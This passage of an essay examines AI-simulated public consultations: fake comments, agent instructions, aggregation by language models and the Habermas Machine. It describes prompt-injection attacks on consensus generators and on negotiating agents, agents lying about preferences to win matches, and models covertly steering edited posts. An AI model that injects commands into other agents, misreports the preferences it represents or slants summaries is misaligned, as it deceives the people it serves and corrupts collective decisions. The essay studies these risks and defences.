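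Weiss explains that a US federal agency making a rule must consider every relevant comment and justify its decision in light of them, but doesn't have to do what most of them ask. The people who paid for 8.5 million comments on net neutrality evidently expected the number to matter anyway. Klink likewise said in his sponsored article, quoted by Takemura, that the volume of emails had "made a massive difference".

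Weighing reasons has its own problems. Some reasons are factual claims. If someone writes that the assistant reported her by mistake and the police searched her home, the company needs to know whether this happened, and Weiss's program easily produced made-up experiences. A campaign can also submit thousands of different bad arguments, so that nobody has time to find the good ones. And whoever summarises the comments can end up counting them without noticing. In the vaping consultation, officials used software to group individuals' written answers by theme, and judged the strength of the themes in organisations' answers by how often they came up. A company that asks a language model for the "main concerns" in 20,000 comments may likewise get the most frequent ones.

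A more basic problem is that a simulated agreement is a claim about how many people would accept option B, and reasons can't show that. The company could use open comments only to collect arguments, and get its numbers from people it selects at random and contacts itself. It is much harder for an outsider to get a fake person into a random sample than to add fake comments to an open form.

Any stricter check on who takes part also keeps out some real people. Bot Mutiny quotes Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, who warns that every barrier to bots makes it harder for people to take part. In a consultation about reporting crimes, a man the police once arrested by mistake may not want to upload his passport, yet he is one of the people the company most needs to hear from. Credentials that prove someone is a distinct human without revealing their name might help. Asking only for a name does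 little, since the contractors in the net neutrality case used real people's names.

### Who decides what is fake

A sponsor that removes fake participants can also remove real opponents. In the vaping consultation, the flagged responses opposed restrictions that the government itself had proposed. Removing those responses turned a large majority against the proposal into a large majority in favour. The government was probably right to remove them, since it is hard to imagine 90,000 people independently answering only three questions and nearly all giving the same answers. But Maani and Gilmore couldn't verify this, because the health department refused to give them the metadata and released only a summary table and the content of the responses.

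Other cases are less clear, because organised responses can come from real people. An opinion piece in The Critic disputes claims that bots were behind mass opposition to a European Union tax on nicotine products, saying that shops and consumers had passed the link around and sometimes suggested what to write. Environmental groups do the same. By a count cited in The Critic, 99.9% of the 473,461 responses to an EU consultation on corporate governance came through copy-and-paste forms on campaign groups' websites. Anyone judging whether these campaigns are fake should apply the same standard to both.

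Philip Morris, the tobacco company, offered people a tool that wrote their responses to a European tobacco consultation. According to Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, users could choose from eleven "important aspects", of which only one favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't selected. Génération Sans Tabac campaigns against smoking, so it has an interest in discrediting these responses. If its account is right, the senders were real and had agreed to take part, but some of the opinions weren't theirs. Deleting the responses would exclude those people from the consultation, but counting the responses in full would credit them with arguments they never made.

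The company will face similar decisions if a privacy group gives its members a chatbot that writes their comments. It could later ask a sample of them whether the comments match their views, but it might learn little, since the air district got only five replies from 172 people. It would do better to email each sender a copy when the comment arrives and count the comment only if they confirm it. This would catch comments that use a real person's address without their knowledge, but not those from an invented person with a working mailbox. To find those, the company has to rely on patterns in the data, and it should write down which patterns justify removing a response before it knows which option the suspicious responses support.

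## Instructing the agents that negotiate

Suppose the company keeps out every fake participant and gives each real one a single agent to argue for them. Some participants can still have more influence than others, because someone has to tell each agent how to argue. A privacy campaigner might tell hers to write at length and concede nothing. A man the police arrested by mistake might want the same rule but tell his agent to be brief and polite. If the company writes the instructions, it can make one side's agents more forceful without changing the views they represent.

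In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how much such instructions matter. They had groups of five agents divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for their data. Each agent interviewed a simulated person, then spoke for that person in a group discussion, writing one message per round. After each round, a separate model called the Policy Writer drafted a budget. The researchers chose budgets because, when agents drafted rules in words, they agreed too easily to show who had influence.

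The researchers started 6,000 deliberations and lost 53 because models refused to discuss biological research, which left 5,947. They randomly varied six things for each agent:

- the length of its messages, from about 5 to 100 words
- how cooperative it was, from 1 to 10
- how analytical it was, from 1 (simple emotional appeals) to 10 (step-by-step logic)
- whether it stated its person's preferred percentages, exaggerated them or gave no numbers
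- its place in the speaking order
- which of five models it ran on

They measured influence by how closely the group's final budget matched the one the simulated person had wanted before the discussion:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the percentage the person wanted for priority *i*, and gᵢ is the percentage the group gave it. Suppose a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 20, 25 and 25. The differences are 10, 10, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80, which means 80% of the money goes where the person wanted it.

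Five of the six factors made a difference. Agents had more influence if they wrote more, cooperated less, stated numbers or spoke later. Those running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and those on Mistral Large had less. Being more analytical had no detectable effect.

A second experiment, with 6,000 deliberations among agents that all ran on Google's Gemini models, shows the size of these effects.

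| Change to one agent | Gain in similarity, in points | Gain from the largest change tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 | 3.4 (from 5 to 100 words) |
| One step less cooperative | 0.34 | 3.1 (from 10 to 1) |
| Stating the person's true numbers | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Exaggerating the person's numbers | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Speaking one place later | 0.44 | 1.8 (from first to last) |
| Using a more influential Gemini model | – | 1.28 (from least to most influential) |

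The gain from writing 100 words instead of 5 was over half as large as the gain from having an agent in the discussion at all, which was only 6.22 points on a scale of 100. The average final budget had a similarity of 74.99 with the wishes of people represented in that group, and 68.77 with the wishes of people whose agents were in other groups.

The effects may also add up, in which case an agent that writes five words at a time, cooperates fully and gives no numbers would gain its person about 1.5 points over having no agent. One that writes 100 words at a time, refuses to compromise and states true numbers would gain about 10.4 points. The first person would have little more say than someone without an agent, despite being officially represented.

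Exaggerating worked no better than telling the truth. In the first experiment, agents that stated true numbers had more influence than those that exaggerated, and in the second the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is encouraging, because exaggerating does increase a person's influence when a sponsor simply averages people's answers. But the researchers tested only one way of exaggerating, and a subtler one might work better. They told these agents to wait for the first draft and then demand far more than the person they represented wanted, so the agents may have lost influence by starting late.

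The hypothetical company could use these effects without writing a conclusion into any persona. It could describe the people who want privacy as friendly and brief, and the people who fear crime as determined and thorough. Both descriptions might fit many real people, and an outsider who checked the personas for prewritten conclusions would find none.

### What participants want from an agent

Anthis and colleagues also ran a study with 746 Americans, after excluding 68 who failed an attention check. Each participant went through three processes in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a model interviewed them and wrote the budget on its own.

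Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10, giving the direct discussion an average of 7.6, the agent 6.9 and the single model 6.1. By this measure, the agent closed just over half of the gap between the single model and the direct discussion. The researchers' headline figure of 68% comes from a longer satisfaction questionnaire. On fairness, the agent closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference from the direct discussion was not statistically significant. However, the direct discussion included no other humans. When asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among people, participants were evenly split.

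Participants also seemed to like agents that fought for them. The researchers had randomly assigned each agent a level of cooperativeness, and participants with less cooperative agents leaned more towards being represented by an agent rather than speaking for themselves. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". Yet 80% of participants said they were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate agents to influence the process. If people can choose how their own agents behave, many may choose the same behaviour that worries them in other people's agents.

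### If everyone pulls the same levers

Anthis and colleagues warn that people could exploit these effects once they learn about them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forceful agent takes 3 points from a mild opponent, but both sides lose 1 point for each forceful agent because the group misses good compromises. If only one side is forceful, it gains 2 and the other loses 4. If both are forceful, each loses 2. Each side does better by being forceful whatever the other does, so both choose to be forceful and end up worse off than if both had stayed mild.

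The experiments don't show how much harm this race would do, because the researchers varied each agent separately and never deliberately made a whole group forceful. If every agent writes 100 words instead of 5, probably nobody gains, because no agent stands out, and the transcript is 20 times as long for anyone who wants to check it. Until everyone has caught up, those who learn the trick first have an advantage, and a lobby group is more likely to learn it early than an individual such as a night-shift nurse.

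Stubbornness also carried no penalty in the budget experiments, because the Policy Writer produced a budget whatever the agents did. Most negotiations can end without a deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition, led from MIT, in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, a lease and a job offer, and could walk away from any of them. A language model rated how warm and dominant each set of instructions was.

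Warm agents reached more deals, which earned them more points overall in the negotiations over several issues at once. But when agents reached a deal, the warm ones got less out of it and the dominant ones got more, partly at the expense of the total value the two sides created. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, which is now old, so newer models may respond differently to warmth.

Whether being forceful helps an agent therefore depends on what happens if the agents don't agree. If the fallback is an assistant that reports nobody, an instruction to concede nothing helps the agents that want option A and hurts those that represent possible victims.

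Instructions can make an agent manipulative as well as stubborn. The agent that claimed the most value in the competition sent messages that its opponents' models treated as commands, which made them reveal their bargaining positions. This is a form of prompt injection, which can also target the model that combines people's views. The opposing agents rated their dealings with this agent among the worst 4% in the competition. The competition's ranking included those ratings, so the agent's methods hurt its ranking. A simulated agreement usually has no such penalty, and a sponsor that looks only at the final rule might never find out how the agents reached it.

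The agent with the best combined results prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and kept its notes hidden from opponents. It reached a deal 81% of the time and claimed more value than 93% of the other agents, yet its opponents were among the most satisfied. An honest participant who knows she needs to defend herself can therefore do so without attacking anyone.

### Stronger and weaker agents

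People who give their agents the same instructions may still have agents of different quality. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for the company's staff and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the experiment took place in December 2025 with 69 employees. Anthropic secretly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that with the stronger model, sellers got $2.68 more per item and buyers paid $2.45 less. The average deal was worth about $22, so each difference was more than a tenth of the price. The people with the weaker model didn't notice that they were doing worse.

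*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that more powerful models can get better deals, and warned that this could widen economic inequality. The effect may be smaller in deliberation. In the budget experiment with Gemini models, the most and least influential models differed by 1.28 points, well under half the effect of message length. The gap between models from different companies was wider. If the company lets participants bring their own agents, those who pay for a better one will have an advantage. The company can remove that advantage by supplying everyone with the same model, but this gives it control over all the agents.

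When everyone has the same model, agents can benefit the whole group. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each chip worth different amounts to different players. In one game, an AI advisor suggested moves. In another, a coach commented on moves the players had planned, and in a third, players could let a delegate act for them. Groups with delegates captured about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains from trade than earlier groups without AI, but the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the three comparisons made. Groups with advisors or coaches did about as well as those without AI, apparently because people changed or ignored good suggestions.

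Even so, 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor next time, and only 19% the delegate. People evidently want to control what is done in their name. A sponsor can give them that control by letting them edit their agents' instructions, but this also gives them the means to outmanoeuvre others, which the sponsor would otherwise hold itself.

### Do agents lie about preferences?

When the discussion ends in a vote, an agent can also gain influence by misreporting what the person it represents wants. An agent told to "report her ranking" should do so honestly, but one told to "get her the best result" may have to lie. Under the Borda count described earlier, two people who favoured option B could make it win by falsely ranking option C above A. An agent might think of this tactic where many people never would.

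The best evidence comes from a related problem, in which applicants rank schools or jobs and a rule matches them. Under a rule called the Boston mechanism, each school first admits applicants who ranked it first. An applicant who ranks a very popular school first and doesn't get in may find her second choice already full, so she can sometimes do better by lying about her preferences. Under another rule, deferred acceptance, schools keep their places open to better-qualified applicants until the end, and an applicant can't gain by hiding her favourite.

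*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested agents running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under both rules. Under deferred acceptance, the agents told the truth 95% of the time in two of the test markets, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents often lied, and those that did frequently got better places than they would have if everyone had been honest. Some agents named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, though the prompt had mentioned neither.

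A strategyproof rule may therefore work better with agents than with people, who often lie even when it can't help them. A rule that rewards lying may work worse with agents, because they are better at spotting the opportunity. But in most cases, Gemini's agents told the truth only 70 to 90% of the time under a more complicated strategyproof rule. GPT's agents lied more when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools, although the rules were identical. The agents also knew everyone's preferences, which would make lying easier than in most real procedures.

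It is less clear whether models vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 600 small elections under five voting rules. In half of them, one voter can get a better result by lying. The prompts ask the model to vote sincerely, to get the best result, to remember that honesty matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory. The researchers have not published any results from language models. In their baseline, a voter who fills in a random valid ballot gets a better result in 22% of the elections where lying can help, so a model would have to beat that rate to show skill.

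### When more influence is fair

Giving every agent equal influence isn't always the right aim. A man the police arrested by mistake knows how a misunderstanding turns into an arrest, and his agent may need 100 words to explain it, while the agent of someone with no strong view may need ten. Anthis and colleagues accept that people with more detailed or firmer views may reasonably have agents that say more or concede less. But anyone can instruct an agent to behave as though they had such views.

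Some advantages, such as speaking last or using a more expensive model, have no such justification, because they have nothing to do with what a person knows or stands to lose. Stating numbers is different, because it makes a person's wishes clearer and everyone can do it. The company could ask every participant for numbers.

The influence of length is harder to judge. The researchers assigned length at random, so the agents that wrote more didn't represent better-informed people. But a longer message can include more of a person's reasons, and those reasons should be able to change the group's mind. To find out whether length matters by itself, the company could pad some messages with repetition and see whether the result changes. If it does, agents are gaining influence by writing more, even when they give no more reasons.

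It is also worrying that analytical agents had no more influence than agents that made emotional appeals, because supporters of deliberation hope that the better argument will win. The experiment varied the style of the arguments and not their quality, so it doesn't show that better arguments lose, but it gives no sign that careful reasoning was rewarded either.

An agent can represent its person faithfully by refusing to compromise. Someone who thinks it is always wrong for an assistant to inform on its user may not want an agent that compromises on this. But if agents also copy people's manners, someone who holds the same conviction politely will tend to get less. Critics of human deliberation have long complained that it favours confident, high-status speakers. Anthis and colleagues tried to reduce this by hiding identities and giving each agent one message per round, and they also suggest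 limits on speaking. An agent that imitates its person's confidence would bring back some of this inequality.

### Reading the transcripts

A reader with the transcripts can first count how much each agent wrote and note who spoke last. If the agents for one option wrote three times as much as the others, the company should explain why. The reader can then compare each agent's demands with its person's interview. An agent is exaggerating if it asks for 100% when its person asked for 60%, and it is too stubborn if it calls something non-negotiable that its person called a preference.

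An agent's concessions often reveal more than its demands. If a privacy agent gives up option A after someone shows that option B would expose very few conversations, the argument may have persuaded it. An agent that gives up after an opponent merely repeats a demand was probably told to be agreeable. One that suddenly reveals the limits of the person it represents, or follows an opponent's unrelated request, may have been attacked.

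Vaccaro and colleagues found that an agent's wording also gives clues to its instructions. Agents with warm instructions expressed more gratitude, while those with dominant instructions hedged less and asked more direct questions. These differences are averages over many negotiations, so they are more useful for comparing the two sides than for judging one message. An agent may also be blunt because the person it represents is.

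The company can't count on participants to complain, since the people with weaker agents in Project Deal noticed nothing wrong. It would do better to rerun the discussion with the instructions swapped, so that the privacy agents argue the way the crime-prevention agents did and vice versa, while everyone's views stay the same. The company should run both versions several times, because agents' answers vary by chance. If option C usually wins before the swap and option A usually wins after it, the result depends on the instructions.

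## Letting a language model combine the views

Even if the agents argue fairly, the company still has to turn their opinions into one rule. It could count votes, or it could give all the opinions to a language model and ask which rule people would accept. Using a model is quick and may produce a compromise that nobody had proposed, but the model combines the opinions by a method that nobody has written down. Anyone can work out in advance what a majority vote or a median will produce from a given set of opinions, whereas the company has to run the model to find out, and a second run may give a different answer.

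The company can test a model for the properties that voting theorists use to judge voting rules. Under an anonymous rule, the result doesn't depend on who holds which view. A neutral rule treats the options alike, so swapping everyone's support for two options also swaps their results. Under a monotonic rule, extra support for the winning option can't make it lose. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with only two options, majority voting is the only rule that has all three properties and under which one person's change of mind always breaks a tie.

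The company tests anonymity by shuffling the opinions and checking that the result stays the same. It tests neutrality by swapping the labels, so that "never report" becomes option C and "report any serious crime" becomes option A, and checking that the same policy wins under its new name. It tests monotonicity by adding a supporter of the winning option and checking that it still wins. It has to run each version many times.

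Suppose the model reads the same ten opinions 100 times and chooses option B in 70 of the runs. The company then adds an eleventh participant who also favours B, and B wins only 45 of 100 runs. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so this participant would have helped B more by not taking part. Perhaps she wrote awkwardly, or perhaps she mentioned that the assistant once mistook her novel for a murder plot, which counts against B even though she supports it. That fact would be a legitimate reason for the drop. To rule it out, the company should add supporters who say only that they favour B.

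Swapping labels catches only crude biases, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. For a stronger test of neutrality, the company could give the model six bare statements of support for A and four for B, then reverse the numbers. If the model picks B both times, it favours B regardless of which has more support. This test doesn't work with full opinions, because changing the label on an argument for privacy doesn't make it an argument for reporting.

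*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether two models' summaries favoured comments near the start or end of lists of 500 and 1,000. It found no consistent pattern, which is somewhat reassuring. (*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the work as showing the opposite.) But the test measured average effects, so one ordering of the comments could still favour option A and another option B. The company should therefore run its own test.

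### Unusual reasons and one-sided edits

The same researchers found a more worrying bias against unusual opinions. They collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarise them. They also asked 4,500 other people to rate how well summaries reflected their own views, and trained a small model on most of those ratings to score the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries scored about 0.036 lower for representing unusual opinions than for representing the others. For opinions picked at random, the gap was about 0.001.

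A gap of 0.036 is small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. But all 18 models showed the gap, and a small average gap can include large losses for some opinions. If an opinion scores 0.6 when a summary covers it and 0 when it doesn't, leaving out 6% of the unusual opinions would produce the same gap.

Most of these opinions were unusual in their reasons, not in the side they took. One participant, for instance, liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. On two topics, the researchers also asked people whether their views differed from most Americans', and summaries again covered those who said yes less well. Yet this group and the group with unusual opinions had less than 10% of their members in common. A man the police once arrested by mistake may hold the common view that the assistant should never report anyone, but for a reason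 few others have. A summary could count his view correctly but leave out that reason.

Models can also shift the opinions they include. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. Every model pushed posts in a consistent direction on at least some topics. Google's Gemma 3, for example, tended to make posts more favourable to feminism. The main analysis covered only edits that left the writer on the same side, and a writer might well approve such an edit without noticing the change.

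The company can't rule out this bias in a model by asking for its opinion of the police. The views that models expressed directly correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. For example, models expressed favourable views of atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

These shifts can build up if people read each other's edited words and respond to them. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by assuming that each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view, with weight λ, and what they read from others. Each edit keeps a share *m* of an opinion and pulls the rest towards a fixed point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly spread, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

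(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

With λ = 0.2 and *m* = 0.9, the final shift is nearly three times the original one. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with edits based on Gemma's, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the original. These simulations modeled people with equations, so real opinions may shift less. But the Habermas Machine's cycle of drafts and criticism is a similar loop.

A sponsor could also create a bias with one sentence in the prompt. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X in which the Grok model explains a post, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported the writer's position more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. They then removed the four guidelines in X's published prompt one at a time. The bias stopped being statistically significant only when they removed a guideline about challenging mainstream narratives.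 That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so someone checking the prompt for political bias could easily miss it.

### Should a model have this job?

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, and better models would not fully answer their objection. People with opposing interests have to live with a decision, so those who lose need a reason to accept it. Lazar and Manuali think a procedure provides that reason only if it is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. Someone who loses a majority vote can check the count, but if a model processes everyone's opinions and chooses option B, a person who wanted another option can't see how it reached that result. She can't rule out tampering, or the possibility that the model would have chosen B whatever opinions it was given.

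They also doubt that models have much to add. They argue that politics rarely lacks proposals, and that people may endorse a model's statement because it is too vague to reveal their disagreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) similarly objects that participants' approval of the Habermas Machine's statements can't show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that offended nobody.

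Lazar and Manuali see more promise in informal public debate, where models could moderate discussions, rank social media posts, translate, and help people find information. They think models could eventually summarise public consultations, once researchers can better measure whether a summary is faithful. They also see little harm in using models to help the public design chatbots, by which they mean setting norms for how a chatbot converses. The company's rule also governs a chatbot, but it could send the police to someone's home, so the company can't easily claim this exception.

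One reply is that human officials are opaque too, since nobody can inspect the mind of a civil servant who reads 20,000 comments and reports the main themes. Lazar and Manuali answer that the public can hold officials to account, and that different officials' biases tend to cancel out, while a single model repeats its bias wherever people use it. Using several models would help less than it seems, because all 18 summarisers neglected unusual opinions and Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across model families.

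The company could also publish the prompt and settings and use a model that anyone can download. Critics could then rerun the procedure to check for tampering. They could confirm that the model chooses B, but they would not learn why. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* treats neglect of minorities, flattery and false consensus as problems for further research and human oversight. Progress on these would improve the model's answers, but the losing side still could not check the reasons behind them.

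### Letting an algorithm choose

A stronger reply is to have an explicit algorithm, rather than the model, choose the statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which a language model writes candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate them. The algorithm selects a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the participants.

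Suppose the company wants five statements to represent 100 participants, so that each stands for 20 people. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It asks the model for the statement that maximises the 20th-highest rating, so that at least 20 people like it as much as possible.
2. It adds the statement to the slate and assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings.
3. It sets those 20 people aside and repeats the process with the rest.

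If the model's answers are perfect, the slate has a property called balanced justified representation. Let *n* be the number of people, *k* the number of statements, uᵢ(α) person *i*'s rating of statement α, and ω(i) the statement assigned to that person. Each statement on the slate stands for an equal share of the people, give or take one. There is then no group of at least *n*/*k* people, no statement α and no threshold θ for which every member of the group has

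uᵢ(α) ≥ θ and uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ

In the company's case, if 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least 5 out of 6, at least one of them gets a statement that they rate 5 or more. All 20 are still available until the algorithm sets the first of them aside, so the model could have proposed that statement. If it proposed a different one, that one must also have earned at least 5 from 20 people, including the person set aside.

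This guarantee is modest because it protects only one member of the group. It also applies to a slate of statements, but the company needs a single rule. If 60 people want option A and 40 want option B, the slate might contain three statements for A and two for B, and someone would still have to choose. Asking for a slate of one doesn't help much, because the group in the definition would then have to include all 100 people, and the guarantee wouldn't apply to a statement that 99 of them preferred. The method is better suited to showing what people think before a vote than to replacing the vote.

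For a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 Americans about abortion in August 2024 and used GPT-4o, now an old model, to produce five statements from their answers. They asked another 100 people to rate the statements, then assigned 20 of these people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali take the other 16 as people who noticed a significant gap between the statements and the opinions behind them, even though none of the 16 had supplied those opinions and 15 of them rated their statement "well" or "very well".

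Comparing the algorithm with GPT-4o alone is more informative. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. The algorithm therefore improved the slate only a little. Its main advantage is that critics can check how it selected the statements, at least if they trust the predicted ratings.

Those predictions missed by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. In a sequel, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, worked out what such errors cost. If no prediction is wrong by more than β points, and the model's proposals fall short of the requested rating by at most δ points, the guarantee weakens by

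2β + δ

points. With β = 2 and δ = 0, 20 people who would all give some statement a 6 ("exceptionally") might all end up with one that they rate 2 ("moderately"). No algorithm can promise better with predictions that poor. An average error of 0.93 doesn't rule this out, because β is the largest error. The model may also overlook popular statements. If it finds statements with only 80% of the best possible support, the guarantee protects groups of 25 and no longer groups of 20.

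These are worst cases, and the algorithms did much better in simulations. Boehmer and colleagues also tried their method on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving a city. They tested each slate against 100 rival statements. Between 5 and 19% of the rivals showed that the slate had wrongly ignored a group, compared with 13 to 68% for four simpler methods. However, a language model supplied the ratings for this test too.

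A fair slate can also be manipulated. A participant can change her predicted ratings by overstating her objections, and a sponsor can change everyone's by adjusting the prompt used to make the predictions. Both papers warn about prompt injection, and Boehmer and colleagues say that their work should at most inform decisions. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the slate and on statements written by other participants, and the sponsor would adopt the slate only if the votes revealed no group that it had ignored. This check relies on real votes, so it would work even if an attacker had taken over the model.

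### Prompt injection

Anyone who can submit an opinion can try to use it to give the model instructions. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested such attacks on real opinions from the British experiments with the Habermas Machine. For each of 62 questions that began with "Should", they had a model write a consensus statement twice, once from the original three to six written opinions and once with one of those opinions replaced by an attack. They then checked whether the attack changed the statement's position, which could be for the policy, against it, or neither. They counted only cases in which the original statement had matched the balance of opinion.

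Some attacks were instructions for the model to abandon its task. Others began with a false claim that the consensus was already finished, followed by a new task. Each attack pushed for or against the policy in one of five styles: emotional appeals, invented experts, false statistics, direct orders, or claims that agreement was impossible.

All three models tested (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B) were vulnerable, but all were small. Gudiño and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded for different balances of opinion, but give no overall rate. Attacks changed the result most often when opinion was evenly split. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible tended to work better than emotional appeals or false statistics, although the estimates were imprecise.

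Part of the weakness in close cases may come from the close split itself rather than from the language model. Suppose two people want the assistant to report threats to life, two don't, and one is unsure. If an attack replaces one opponent's opinion, supporters lead two to one among the remaining opinions, so a simple count would change too. To measure the extra power of an attack, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary opinion on the same side. A sponsor should still worry about close cases, because an attacker has the most to gain there.

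The attacks also helped some parties' positions more than others. Gudiño and colleagues compared the results with the parties' 2024 manifestos, although no party had taken part. When a group was strongly for or against a policy, attacks were more likely to move the result towards positions held by the Conservatives and Reform UK than towards those of left-wing parties that support independence for Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. This doesn't prove that the models are biased towards the right, because questions about education and the environment were easier to attack than questions about taxes and spending, and the parties may differ in which of these policies they support.

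The researchers then built a defence in three stages. First, a detector deleted any attacks it found. It caught 99.31% of the attacks on the training questions and flagged none of the real opinions. Second, software reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons. Third, the researchers trained the model that writes the consensus to follow the average of those positions.

With all three stages, attacks against the group's leaning no longer changed the result when the group clearly leaned one way. In other cases with a clear leaning, the statement sometimes became ambiguous but rarely switched sides. Most of the improvement came from the third stage. The first two alone gave uneven results, and near an even split they were sometimes worse than no defence. Even the full defence often made an evenly divided group seem to agree or disagree. Another drawback was that, at one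 balance of opinion, the defended model changed its verdict in more than half of the cases without an attack.

The detector's success may not last either, because all the attacks were of known kinds. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a thesis that includes an updated version of this work, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) warns that better detectors may lead to more sophisticated attacks.

The thesis describes the third stage, the most effective part of the defence, as enforcing a majority rule fixed in advance. This stage therefore trained the model to imitate a written aggregation rule, which the model did imperfectly. If the company only wants to know which option has most support, it would do better to have a model classify each opinion separately and an ordinary program count the results. An order injected into one opinion could then change only how the model classified that opinion,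 so it would do no more damage than a false vote. The company would lose the compromises that a model can write, unless it added the model's drafts to the list of options and let people vote on them.

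## Measuring agreement without rewarding vague or forced consensus

If people vote on a model's drafts and the company chooses the one that the most people would endorse, a vague draft can beat a useful one. Suppose the model offers the hypothetical company two drafts. One says that the assistant should balance users' privacy against public safety. The other says that it should report a user only when a life is in danger. Nearly everyone can endorse the first, including people who want the assistant to report nobody and people who want it to report every serious crime. The first draft therefore wins, but the company still doesn't know what the assistant should do when a user describes a plan to hurt someone. Whoever writes the training examples will decide that, and can say that the public agreed.

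A draft can also gain support by leaving out whatever people disagree about. If a version of option B omits whether staff check reports, people who insist on a check and people who oppose one may both support it. A model trained to maximise predicted endorsement could learn to write such drafts without anyone intending it.

A sponsor can also raise the figure more crudely, by telling each objector that the rest of the group has accepted the statement and asking again until they give in, or by counting silence as assent. If 100 people receive a draft, 40 approve, 10 object and 50 never reply, the sponsor can truthfully report that 40% approved, that 80% of those who replied approved, or that 90% raised no objection.

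### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built, is the best-known system that writes statements to win endorsement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, compare it to a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes terms. It has two parts, both based on Chinchilla, a language model that is now very old. It works like this:

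1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select statements for the group.
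5. The members rank these statements themselves, and each privately criticises the winner.
6. The machine writes new statements in response to the criticisms. The members rank those, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

The voting rule keeps near-duplicates from splitting the vote. The machine first predicts endorsement, then measures it with a real vote. A company that simulated the whole agreement would keep the prediction and drop the vote, so it couldn't tell when the reward model was wrong.

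The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In the main comparison, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be a human mediator, who received some training and a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on how well the statements included the minority's view or how fairly they summarised the opinions.

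Participants also preferred the revised statements to the originals 64 to 68% of the time. They might have liked a statement more only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine was given them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked those statements higher, so the criticisms had improved the text.

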